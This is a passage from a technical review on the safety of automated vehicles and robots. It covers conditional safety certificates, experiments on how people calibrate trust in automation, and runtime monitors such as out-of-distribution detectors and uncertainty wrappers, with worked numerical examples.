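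For a robot demonstrator, Fraunhofer IESE built tools that turn a conditional safety certificate (ConSert) into a program. Each program has about 150 lines of fixed code and roughly ten more for each element of the certificate, which is short enough for engineers to review by hand. The institute ran such programs on a 64 MHz processor with 256 kB of working memory, comparable to the chips in safety-critical products. But it had no verified compiler for them, and its sample application used robot software that is unsuitable for safety-critical work. It had also not finished integrating ConSerts into Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs).

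In 2024, Schneider and colleagues wrote that work on dynamic risk management as a whole was still at an early stage, and that the lack of shared formats and protocols was a significant obstacle. For example, a baler can't use a tractor's guarantee unless both manufacturers define it the same way.

These tests make it plausible that machines can evaluate certificates with little computation, but they don't measure how often a guarantee is false while it is in force. Researchers have counted safety violations for other methods. In tests, *CoSafe* (2026), a different approach to cooperation between automated vehicles, reduced violations such as collisions and deadlocks even when communication was imperfect. A similar test of ConSerts would be much more informative than another worked example.

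### Conditions that nobody foresaw

The main objection is that a ConSert covers only the conditions its designers foresaw. Schneider and colleagues accept this limit in their 2024 paper, which describes the method as dividing unknown surroundings into a series of foreseen variants. If the car's camera misses people in reflective strips, as two cars in IIHS's night tests seemed to, the 30-metre guarantee will stay in force even though it is false.

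A ConSert also depends on the monitors that supply its evidence. The baler, for example, might use satellite positioning and a map to decide whether it is far enough from houses to apply the weaker safety requirement. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that this mechanism must be safe too, but assumed in their example that it could be.

Reich and colleagues reply that engineers must build each monitor to the same safety standard as the hazard it guards against. They put the platoon's hazard in the most demanding automotive category, so the speed monitors must meet that standard. Engineers can, for example, compare wheel speed with an estimate based on engine speed, since the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. If they can't measure something well enough, they can keep assuming the worst case. Conventional certification also depends on foresight. ConSerts use the same hazard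 analysis as conventional certification and leave only the final checks until the system is operating.

This reply is convincing for speed, but less so for a camera that uses machine learning. Schneider and colleagues (2024) say that no available method provides strong evidence that such a component will always work as intended, so safety must depend on other safeguards. They also suggest comparing the camera's current images with its training data and lowering the machine's assessed capability when the two differ greatly. This could catch some conditions that nobody listed, but the comparison can also fail.

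The comparison with conventional certification also leaves out a benefit of worst-case design. Such a design is too cautious most of the time, and the extra safety margin gives some protection against hazards that nobody considered. ConSerts improve performance partly by reducing that margin. If a guarantee about the leader's brakes lets a truck follow 10 metres closer at 80 km/h, the truck has almost half a second less to respond to hazards the certificate doesn't cover.

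## Do people adjust their reliance to the conditions?

The shuttle is programmed to slow down when a certificate changes from an 80-metre guarantee to a 30-metre one. A person supervising a machine has to know that darkness matters, notice that it is getting dark, and act differently. She can learn that darkness matters by being told or by watching the machine fail. Psychologists have studied both ways of learning, mostly with simulated air traffic, simulated driving and simple tasks on a screen.

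### Telling people when the machine is weak

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers use an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training that included this fact.

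The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the situations where it was weaker, as Masalonis had hoped, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, so the warning had made them more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling the two apart. This could still be worthwhile, because missing a real conflict is usually much worse than checking a false one.

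The trained group also reported accepting the tool's judgements without question more often than the untrained group, which was generally the right choice. Acceptance was related to how much each controller trusted the tool only in the untrained group, perhaps because the trained controllers had a rule about when to believe the tool and depended less on a general feeling about it.

A later experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did find a benefit from training, but only when people were busy. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 novices to reroute flights around storms. For each flight, participants chose among six routes that differed in weather, congestion and delay, and scored more points for better ones. They had four minutes to reroute five flights, and looking up a route's details took three seconds. In most scenarios,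 a tool recommended one or three of the routes.

The tool used one of two algorithms, and its reliability depended on the algorithm and the direction of the flights together:

| | Eastbound flights | Westbound flights |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Algorithm Y | Unreliable | Reliable |

Keeping a record for each algorithm, or for each direction, would not have helped participants, since each was reliable half the time. The researchers told all participants that the tool's reliability would vary, but explained the pattern to only half, who also got a reference card. Everyone could see the algorithm and the direction before each scenario.

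When participants had few other duties, the two groups scored about the same. When they also had to handle frequent messages and warnings, the trained group scored significantly higher. Woroch and colleagues argue that people with spare time could check the routes themselves, so they didn't need to know when to trust the tool. This seems right, so conditional trust probably matters most when the operator is too busy to check the machine's work.

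The benefit was small, however. It was at most 7 or 8%, because both groups averaged between roughly 4,000 and 4,300 points per scenario. One reason is that even the unreliable tool wasn't very bad, since any single route it recommended was always the second or third best of the six. The training would have been more valuable with a tool that sometimes recommended flying into a storm. Each group also had only eight people, and six of the 16 participants worked at the FAA's own human factors laboratory, so those six may have been unusually alert to the tool's weaknesses.

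### Finding out from experience

Most users don't get a reference card, so Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether people notice changes in reliability by themselves in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Participants saw a picture of small squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say whether it contained more blue or more orange. This was hard because the ratio was always 51 to 49. An automated aid suggested an answer. The cover story was that the pictures were soil samples from six sites and that the aid's accuracy might vary between sites. Participants did 50 trials at each site, 300 in total, and rated their trust in the aid every ten trials.

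| Group | Aid's reliability at the six sites | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% | High at first, then fell |
| Rising from 50% | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | Fell |
| Rising from 70% | 70%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Rose, then levelled off |

One group started with an aid that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Their trust kept falling while the aid improved, and they didn't regain it even when the aid became perfect. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

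That advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. The group that started at 70% came from a second experiment with new participants. At the first site, they trusted their aid less than the other group trusted the coin toss, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the aid. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they had little evidence on which to base their trust. They also visited each site only once and could only notice that the aid had changed, whereas someone who drives in the dark every evening has many chances to connect darkness with the machine's failures.

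Changes in trust also did not match changes in performance. In the group that started at 50%, participants' accuracy improved as the aid improved, even though their trust fell. In the group that started at 70%, trust rose but participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%. The aid was always right at the last three sites, so this second group must have rejected correct advice in at least 15% of trials there.

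To measure reliance directly, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task but had participants answer before seeing the aid's suggestion, then let them change their answer. They measured dependence by how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Stated trust didn't change significantly, whether the aid's reliability was rising or falling. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per site in the group with rising reliability and fell by about 3 in the group with falling reliability. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

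Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that people can depend on a machine more without trusting it more. But the same result could occur if participants never noticed how reliable the aid was. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. An aid that is always right disagrees with her only when she is wrong, but if the aid is right half the time, she is right in 70% of their disagreements. People probably feel less sure when they are wrong, so she would switch her answer more often with the better aid.

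Her final accuracy would rise with the aid's reliability too. If she switched in 40% of disagreements regardless of the aid's quality, she would get 82% of answers right with the perfect aid and 62% with the coin toss. So better performance with a better aid doesn't show that someone has adjusted their reliance.

Holland and colleagues also excluded people whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 80 of the 139 people they had recruited. They meant to remove people who weren't paying attention, but they may also have removed people who found the task hard and needed the aid most.

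### Day and night in a driving simulator

*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) is closer to the example of the detector that is worse in the dark. In the experiment, 122 students each took seven trips in a simulated automated car, either all by day or all at night. On the fourth trip, the car met a serious hazard and, depending on the group, avoided it, asked the driver to take over, or failed to react. The students answered 24 questions about their trust in the car after every trip.

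Mishler found no significant difference in trust between day and night driving. He had expected night driving to seem harder and so change how people reacted to the car's errors, but the students didn't rate it as significantly harder.

Equal trust was appropriate because the simulated car worked equally well in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that drivers ignore darkness. No student drove in both conditions, so none could compare the two. To find out whether drivers notice that a machine is worse at night, researchers would have to make it worse at night and have the same people use it during the day and at night.

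More worryingly, trust fell on the fourth trip both when the car failed to react and when it asked the driver to take over, and it did not fully recover in either case over the next three trips. Across all seven trips, Mishler found no significant difference in trust between the two groups. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, distinguish a system limit, where the car hands control back, from a malfunction, which is a sudden error within the conditions the car is supposed to handle. A driver should react to them differently, because a request to take over shows her that the car can't handle one kind of hazard but can detect it, whereas a silent failure gives her reason to doubt the car in other situations too.

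The students may have understood this difference, but the survey couldn't detect it because Mishler asked them to rate the automated system as a whole, over all the trips so far. A student who had stopped trusting the car only for that hazard would have had to report slightly lower trust in the whole system.

### Carrying trust to a new task

People often have to decide whether to rely on a machine for something they have never seen it do. Earlier work by Harold Soh and colleagues examined how trust in a robot's capabilities transfers between tasks. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) also examined the robot's intention, meaning what people think it is trying to achieve.

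They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone. In each round, participants could let the drone choose where to go or give up points to control it themselves. In the first task, the drone searched for targets and photographed them in different weather. The more capable version succeeded every time in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable version succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Some drones also took bigger risks than others to reach more targets.

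The participants then decided whether to delegate two new tasks to the drone, without seeing the results. Mapping needed the same ability to take photographs in bad weather, but involved a different choice, between covering a wide area and making an accurate map. Firefighting needed a different ability but involved the same choice about risk. This let the researchers separate beliefs about the drone's abilities from beliefs about its priorities.

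Whether participants would delegate a task depended on how capable they thought the drone was and what they thought it was aiming for, as well as their overall trust in it. Their beliefs about its capability and its aims seemed to carry over to new tasks separately. This is sensible, because someone who has seen a drone photograph targets well in the rain has good evidence that it can make maps in the rain, but very little that it can put out fires.

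The study provides less evidence about transfer between conditions, because Xie and colleagues measured belief in the drone's ability by asking whether it was excellent at finding targets "in all weather conditions". Participants had no good way to report that they thought it was excellent in sunshine but very poor in storms.

Trust can also spread between parts of a system when it shouldn't. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had people use a simulated smart home with several components, one of which became only 60% reliable halfway through. When the whole home spoke with one voice, people's trust in every component changed, but when it had four voices, only their trust in the faulty component fell. In Lee and See's terms, the separate voices made trust more functionally specific.

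A carmaker could try something similar by giving lane-keeping and pedestrian braking different voices or symbols. It is less clear that this would work for conditions, because the same pedestrian detector operates by day and at night. The carmaker could present night driving as a separate mode with its own name, but Lopez et al. didn't test this.

### What people say and what they do

In the smart home with one voice, people said their trust in all the components had changed, but they reduced their use of only the faulty one. Their behaviour shows that they distinguished between the components quite well, although their trust ratings alone would suggest that they did not.

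The experiments differ in what they measured:

| Study | What participants reported | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Masalonis | Trust, and acceptance of the tool's judgements | Conflicts detected |
| Woroch and colleagues | Reliance on the tool, confidence in each route | Route scores, response times |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Trust, self-confidence | Accuracy |
| Holland and colleagues | Trust, self-confidence | Switches to the aid's answer |
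| Mishler | Trust in the whole system | Reactions to one hazard |
| Xie and colleagues | Trust, the drone's ability and intention | Decisions to delegate |
| Lopez et al. | Trust in each component | Use of each component |

Only Holland et al., Xie et al., and Lopez et al. recorded people's decisions to use the machine or follow its advice. In all three, stated trust was a poor guide to those decisions. Xie et al. told half their participants that another person was controlling the drone, although the same software always controlled it. These participants reported significantly more trust but didn't consistently delegate more.

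Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, argues that the most direct way to measure trust in automated driving is to ask people, because signs such as eye movements and skin response have given mixed results. Asking is reasonable for measuring an attitude, but a questionnaire is much less useful for finding out whether the driver will watch the road after dark, which is mostly what a safety engineer wants to know.

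Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of trust. In Woroch and colleagues' study, people may have accepted the tool's routes in busy scenarios because they had no time to look at alternatives.

### Training, displays and locks

Of the three remedies, training has the best evidence, but the two air traffic experiments tested it under favourable conditions. Woroch and colleagues' participants used their training within the same session of about two and a half hours, with the rule on a card and the relevant conditions on the screen. Mercedes required Drive Pilot's users to watch a video before using the system. They then had to remember the system's limits for months, and some of those limits, such as heavy rain, are hard to judge from the driver's seat.

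Telling people the exact success rate may be worse than telling them in words when the machine is weak. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Wiegmann in which some people who thought an aid was 80% reliable agreed with it about 80% of the time. With two possible answers and no way of knowing when the aid is wrong, this strategy gives an accuracy of:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Agreeing with the machine every time would have given 80% accuracy. At night, when the machine is right 70% of the time, a person who agrees with it at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. For this reason, Woroch and colleagues told their participants when the tool would be reliable but not how reliable it would be. A dispatch program that calculates a reliance threshold still needs a reliability figure, but most people don't decide by calculating a threshold.

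A display that shows how confident the machine is right now could spare people from having to remember anything. Some evidence suggests that simple versions work. Woroch and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and others, in which people made better use of alerts labelled as possible, likely or urgent. More elaborate displays have had less success. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, ran two experiments in which people worked with a program that classified images. Some saw information about the program's confidence, and in the second experiment some also saw a visual cue to how it had reached its decision. People said that this cue helped them understand the program, and there was some sign that they preferred the more complicated displays. But Ingram calls the results inconclusive, and people who feel they understand a program may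 still not know when to overrule it.

A display also works only if the system detects the problem and gives a warning early enough, and some of Tesla's alerts have come too late.

A lock prevents people from using the system outside its limits, so they don't need to remember or notice those limits. None of these experiments tested one. A lock could reduce inattentive driving even if drivers assume that any trip the car allows is safe. Suppose that without a lock, 20% of drivers would fail to watch the road on trips outside the limits. A lock blocks 95% of these trips, but on the other 5%, 80% of drivers fail to watch the road because they think the car would have blocked an unsafe trip. The share of attempted trips outside the limits that go ahead with an inattentive driver still falls from 20% to 4% (0.05 × 0.8). At these rates of inattention, the lock makes things worse only if it lets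 through more than a quarter of the trips it should block.

A lock therefore works well for sunset or the edge of a map, which a car can check almost perfectly. It works much less well for fog, and not at all for a weakness the maker doesn't know about, such as trouble with pedestrians wearing reflective strips. Like an operator's ban on night driving, a lock also prevents drivers from seeing that the system has improved.

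The 80% figure is a guess, and these experiments can't improve it because they all took place in simulators or on screens, where looking away couldn't hurt anyone. For a better estimate, researchers would need to record what car owners believe about their systems' limits and when they take their eyes off the road.

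## How can a machine detect that it has left its tested range?

A lock, a warning display or a conditional certificate works only if the machine can tell what conditions it is in. This is the job of a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the conditions for safe use still hold. A monitor for a car's pedestrian detector could ask four different questions:

1. Has the car broken a limit in its operational design domain (ODD)?
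2. Is a sensor degraded, for example by dirt or glare?
3. Is the input unlike the data that engineers used to train the model?
4. Is the model's output likely to be wrong?

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate the first, third and fourth questions and note that researchers have mostly studied them in isolation. Sensor health should be a separate question because a hardware fault needs a different remedy.

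The answers can easily differ. Suppose a car may drive itself only in daylight, but its training images include plenty of night driving and some glare:

| Situation | Limit broken? | Sensor degraded? | Input unfamiliar? | Output likely wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness on a well-lit street | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Low sun in the camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sofa lying on the road | No | No | Yes | For the sofa, but probably not for people |

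None of the four questions directly checks whether the car has left its tested range, the set of conditions in which its performance has been measured. For example, the ODD might allow snow and the training data might include it, but nobody has measured how well the detector works in snow. If the cameras were clean, the answer to the first three questions would be no, even though the car was outside its tested range. Engineers can close this gap by basing the limits on the test record instead of the ODD.

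### Rules for declared limits

The simplest monitor turns each line of the ODD into a check. The imaginary system from the sample ODD entry may drive on motorways, in daylight above 2,000 lux and in rain below 2.5 mm/h. Its monitor would check the car's position against a map, and the readings of a light meter and a rain sensor against the two limits. If a reading is missing, the monitor should treat that limit as breached, because a failed sensor can't show that conditions are within the limit.

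The limits need a margin for measurement error. If the light meter can read up to 10% too high, the system has to switch off at a reading of 2,200 lux to avoid running when the true level is below 2,000. Setting a higher level for switching back on, perhaps 2,500 lux, can help keep the system from switching on and off repeatedly under passing clouds.

Averaging delays detection. The sample entry averages rain over one minute, so if rain starts suddenly at 10 mm/h, the average takes 15 seconds to reach 2.5 mm/h. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 290 metres in that time.

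Engineers can also set limits on the image itself, such as a minimum brightness. Dario and colleagues point out that these limits don't always match limits on the surroundings. A dark image could come from nightfall, a tunnel or a black lorry just ahead.

It is not obvious which limits matter for a particular model. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports how much a vehicle detector's behavior differed between conditions. On its scale, behavior differed by up to 0.44 between two sets of images from the same weather and light. Daytime rain, snow and overcast skies differed from clear days by about as much, 0.41 to 0.50, but night differed by 1.77 to 2.36. Daytime city streets and highways also differed clearly, by 1.14. There were too few foggy images to judge the effect of fog.

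A limit on darkness would match a real change in this detector's behaviour, but a limit on ordinary rain mostly would not. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, though. Adjusting the detector's confidence threshold for each kind of weather raised its pooled F1 score by at most 0.014.

Rule checks are easy to review, but they cover only conditions that somebody listed and that the car can measure.

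### Checking the sensors

Two simple measures of image quality are the average brightness of the pixels and the contrast, which is the standard deviation of brightness divided by the average. Suppose a clear image has an average brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a standard deviation of 40. Its contrast is 0.40. Fog that blocks half the light from the scene and adds an even grey veil of 100 gives:

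- average = 0.5 × 100 + 100 = 150
- standard deviation = 0.5 × 40 = 20
- contrast = 20 ÷ 150 = 0.13

Contrast therefore reveals the fog, even though the image is brighter than before. It does not reveal darkness, so a monitor must also measure brightness. If every pixel is ten times darker, the average brightness falls from 100 to 10 and the standard deviation from 40 to 4, which leaves the contrast at 0.40.

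Glare can block the camera's view of the road while barely changing the image's averages. A low sun might saturate only 5% of the image, but that 5% could contain the road ahead. The monitor should measure small regions separately and count the pixels at maximum brightness. If a patch stays the same while the rest of the scene moves, there is probably dirt on the lens.

A machine can also check whether its sensors agree. Suppose that at night the camera misses 30% of people and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other. They will disagree about 34% of people (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), which is a strong sign of trouble but doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Both will miss another 3% (0.3 × 0.1), and comparing the sensors won't reveal these misses. This share will be higher if something affects both sensors at once, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian.

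### Measuring unfamiliarity

Out-of-distribution detection doesn't need a list of conditions. Partway through processing an image, a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, its features, and images that look alike to the network get similar features. One common method measures how far a new image is from the training images in this feature space:

*d*(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*ₖ‖

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features for the new image, and *f*ₖ is the list for the *k*-th closest training image. The monitor flags the image if *d*(*x*) exceeds a threshold λ. Using a training image other than the closest, for example the fifth-closest, makes the result depend less on one odd training image.

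Suppose a network has only two features and eight training images. Four are from daytime, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and four are from night, at (6, 5), (6, 6), (7, 5) and (7, 6). With *k* = 2, three new images get these distances:

| New image | Features | Distance to second-closest training image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Ordinary night | (6.5, 5.5) | 0.71 |
| Daytime fog | (4, 3.5) | 2.5 |

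To choose the threshold, engineers measure the distances for familiar images that they kept out of the training set. If 950 out of 1,000 such images have a distance of 1.2 or less, a threshold of 1.2 will flag about 5% of familiar images. Here it flags the foggy image and accepts the other two. The engineers didn't need any foggy images to set the threshold, so the method can catch conditions that nobody foresaw. For the same reason, they don't know what share of foggy images the method will catch.

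The monitor correctly passes the night image because the image resembles the training data. It does not measure the detector's accuracy, so it will raise no alarm even if the detector misses 30 of every 100 people at night.

The choice of distance also matters. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction:

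*D*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)]

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation. In this example the average is (4, 3.5). The foggy image lies at that point, so its distance from the average is zero and it looks like the most typical image possible. Engineers can avoid this mistake by giving day and night images separate averages, as a Gaussian mixture model does.

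What counts as unfamiliar depends on the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) notes that an earlier list of anomalies includes traffic jams, the only situation in which BMW's and Mercedes's Level 3 systems operate. The paper also separates changes to the whole image, such as fog, from new objects in one part of it, and uses a different detector for each. This makes sense because averaging uncertainty over the whole image can hide a small object. If a network's uncertainty is 0.9 for the 1% of pixels that show the object and 0.1 everywhere else, the average rises only from 0.100 to 0.108.

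### False alarms and delay

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour if it checked a camera that takes ten images a second. If one image in 1,000 is foggy and the monitor flags 80% of those, fewer than 2% of the images it flags will be foggy. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.003% to get down to one false alarm an hour.

Fog lasts for many images, so a monitor can add up the evidence instead of judging each image alone. Suppose it adds each image's distance minus 1.0 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 6. Familiar images usually have distances below 1.0 and keep the total near zero. Foggy images with a distance of 2.5 add 1.5 each, so the alarm comes after five images, or half a second. In thin fog with a distance of 1.3, it comes after 21 images, or 2.1 seconds. Doubling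 the alarm level to 12 would make false alarms rarer but would nearly double both delays.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this idea, called CUSUM, to a car's errors in predicting where other road users will go. It evaluates a monitor by its worst-case average detection delay and its mean time to a false alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses similar measures and describes the same trade-off, in which stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection. To choose the right balance, engineers need to know how quickly the car has to respond.

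### Results on road images

Researchers usually report two numbers for detectors of this kind. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the rate of one kind of error when the other is held at 5%, so guessing gives 95%. In most papers it is the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, but some papers swap the two errors.

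On ordinary image benchmarks, nearest-neighbour distance does fairly well, according to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025). It does much worse in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which uses images whose general appearance has also changed. Schmidt and colleagues tested detection of fog on road images:

| Test | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
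| Ordinary images, nearest neighbours | 0.90 to 0.92 | 29 to 41% |
| Images with changed appearance, nearest neighbours | 0.65 | 84% |
| Road images, thick fog | 0.88 | 48% |
| Road images, medium fog | 0.70 | 85% |
| Road images, thin fog | 0.61 | 92% |

The ordinary benchmarks are easier partly because their unfamiliar images are so different from the familiar ones. A monitor may have to tell photos of animals and vehicles from photos of house numbers or textures, whereas a car has to notice that a familiar road has become slightly hazy. For thin fog, detection accuracy is close to chance.

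A monitor that misses thin fog may do little harm if the pedestrian detector still works in it. But fog often thickens gradually, so a monitor that reacts only to thick fog could give its first warning when the car is already in danger.

Schmidt and colleagues also used artificial fog, which they added to existing images. Real fog comes in patches, scatters light from headlights and changes how other people drive, so it could be easier or harder to detect. Benchmarks also tend to contain many unfamiliar images, whereas in use, perhaps one image in thousands is unfamiliar. When unfamiliar images are that rare, a much larger share of the alarms are false, even though the AUROC is the same.

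### Predicting errors instead

Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows how rough this proxy can be. The researchers tried to predict in which photos YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss at least one person. One monitor used each photo's distance to the fifth-closest training image. Another learned from examples of missed people, by comparing the detector's features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model.

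They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the photos in which the detector had found everyone. The last two columns show the share of people that the detector found in the photos that the monitor accepted:

| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary photos | People found, ordinary photos | People found, rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 65.1% | 68.3% |
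| Trained on missed people | 0.93 | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photos, the distance was almost useless because the detector was missing people in photos that looked normal. The trained monitor reduced the share of missed people by 57% on ordinary photos, but by only 16% in bad weather, when a car would need it most.

These were everyday photos with about four people each, not driving footage. The detector missed over a third of the people, so a large share of the photos must have contained at least one miss, and a good monitor has to reject most of those. Setting that many images aside is workable in a photo library but not in driving, because a car can't ignore a large share of what its camera sees.

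*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested unfamiliarity scores on a network that maps lanes from camera images. An image counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were more than half a metre out on average. The best score had an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting failures. It flagged 16% of images, which had an average error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. Discarding the flagged images would reduce the average error by only about 6%.

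A monitor trained on the network's internal features did better, at 0.78. But one that used only the finished map, including the lane shapes and the network's confidence scores, reached 0.83, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. For a system that plans the car's path, a monitor that used only the car's own motion, its driving command and the planned path also did better than one that used internal features, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.87.

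This result is useful to buyers because an outside company might be able to build a good monitor without access to the maker's network. It also suggests a simple baseline that more complicated monitors should have to beat.

Checking a network's internal features could still help when its output looks plausible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the corners of a runway during an aircraft's approach. The network can miss features it needs, such as the runway's edges, even when the image is within the operational design domain (ODD) and several networks agree about it. The paper's monitor checks which features are active and rejects the result if too few useful ones are. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the network's 512 features, but the test set was artificial and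 derived from simulator and satellite images, so the result is weak evidence about a real camera in haze.

### The uncertainty wrapper

An operator deciding whether to rely on a machine needs a probability of error, which a distance in feature space doesn't provide. The uncertainty wrapper, developed by Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, estimates one from outside the model. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, divides the causes of error into three groups:

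- **Model fit:** the model makes some mistakes even with good inputs.
- **Input quality:** rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes the input worse.
- **Scope compliance:** someone may be using the model outside the setting for which its makers trained and validated it.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper that checks scope and input quality. It might check scope by comparing a car's satellite position with the borders of the permitted area. It assesses input quality from information such as a rain sensor's reading. A decision tree then sorts the inputs into groups with similar error rates, such as "dark, with a clean lens". Engineers count the errors in each group on new, representative data and calculate an upper limit for the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.

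The groups are a record by condition that the machine can look up as it drives. Take the detector that missed 9 of 900 people by day and 30 of 100 at night. At 95% confidence, the upper limits are about 1.7% and 38%. Suppose the satellite position leaves a 2% chance that the car is outside the permitted area, and the engineers cautiously count every result there as wrong. The combined estimate by day is:

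1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.017) = 3.7%

At night the same formula gives about 39%. These are estimates of the chance of error under current conditions, so a planner could compare them directly with its reliance threshold.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests an uncertainty wrapper on a network that reads German traffic signs. The team added nine problems to the images, including darkness, haze, low sun and a dirty or steamed-up lens, in combinations based on real weather records. The network misread 7.9% of single images. Taking the majority vote of its readings of a sign so far cut the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

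The improved wrapper could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate of at most 0.72% in 66% of cases. This is much more useful than the overall error rate, because the car can act on the signs in those cases and be careful with the rest.

The guarantee depends on having enough data in each group. At 99.9% confidence, a group with no errors needs about 960 independent images to support an error-rate limit of 0.72%. A group of 200, the smallest that Groß and colleagues allowed, can't support a limit below 3.4%. Their images were also not independent, because they made 28 altered versions of each series and the calibration data came from only 392 series. The confidence is therefore probably below 99.9%, just as repeated images of one bike rack shouldn't count as separate failures.

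Successive images aren't independent during operation, and Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the estimated chances of error for each image gave highly overconfident results. Their method instead learns from features such as how often the earlier readings agreed.

The test left out the scope check and used only images from within the intended setting. It therefore shows that a wrapper can rank known problems by how much they matter, but not that it can detect when the car has left its tested range. An image with a problem missing from the tree, such as an unusual kind of glare, would get the average error rate of whatever group it fell into.

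A decision tree also has sharp boundaries, so the estimated risk might jump when a pedestrian is 15.1 metres away instead of 14.9. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrian images. The best, a random forest, was slightly more accurate overall than the decision tree but far more likely to underestimate the risk. For a safety monitor, an occasional jump in the estimate is probably less of a problem than underestimating the risk.

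### Responding in the time left

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, rely on another sensor, hand over to the driver or stop. The best choice depends on how soon the problem will matter. At 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, some typical cases are:

| Warning | Time left | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset, for a daylight-only system | 20 minutes | Hand over |
| Fog bank 100 metres ahead | 5.6 seconds | Slow down, then hand over |
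| Sun blinding the camera | None | Slow down and rely on radar |
| Unknown object 60 metres ahead | 3.3 seconds | Stop |

Slowing down is useful partly because it gives time for other responses. Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to take over, but a car that keeps its speed would reach the fog bank sooner than that. If the car brakes gently at 3 m/s² to 8 m/s, it takes 3.3 seconds and 43 metres to slow down, then another 7.1 seconds to cover the remaining 57 metres. This gives the driver 10.4 seconds, which is just enough. For the unknown object, there is no time to hand over, but a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 36 metres.

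Schneider and colleagues say that many people doubt whether handing control back to the driver is practical at Level 3, because drivers need more time to regain awareness than today's perception systems can provide by looking ahead. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark based on everyday driving, tests whether models can predict when control will pass between the driver and the automation, up to three seconds in advance. At one false alarm per hour of driving, the best models predicted 28% of these events in one version of the task, 7% in another and 2% in the third. The typical warning came two to three seconds ahead, far short of the ten seconds a driver may need. Drivers also take control for reasons unrelated to the car's limits, so the benchmark doesn't directly test failure warnings.

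Using another sensor is the quickest solution if it is already running and the same problem doesn't affect it. Radar is a good backup for a camera blinded by the sun, but it is less useful for reading a traffic sign.

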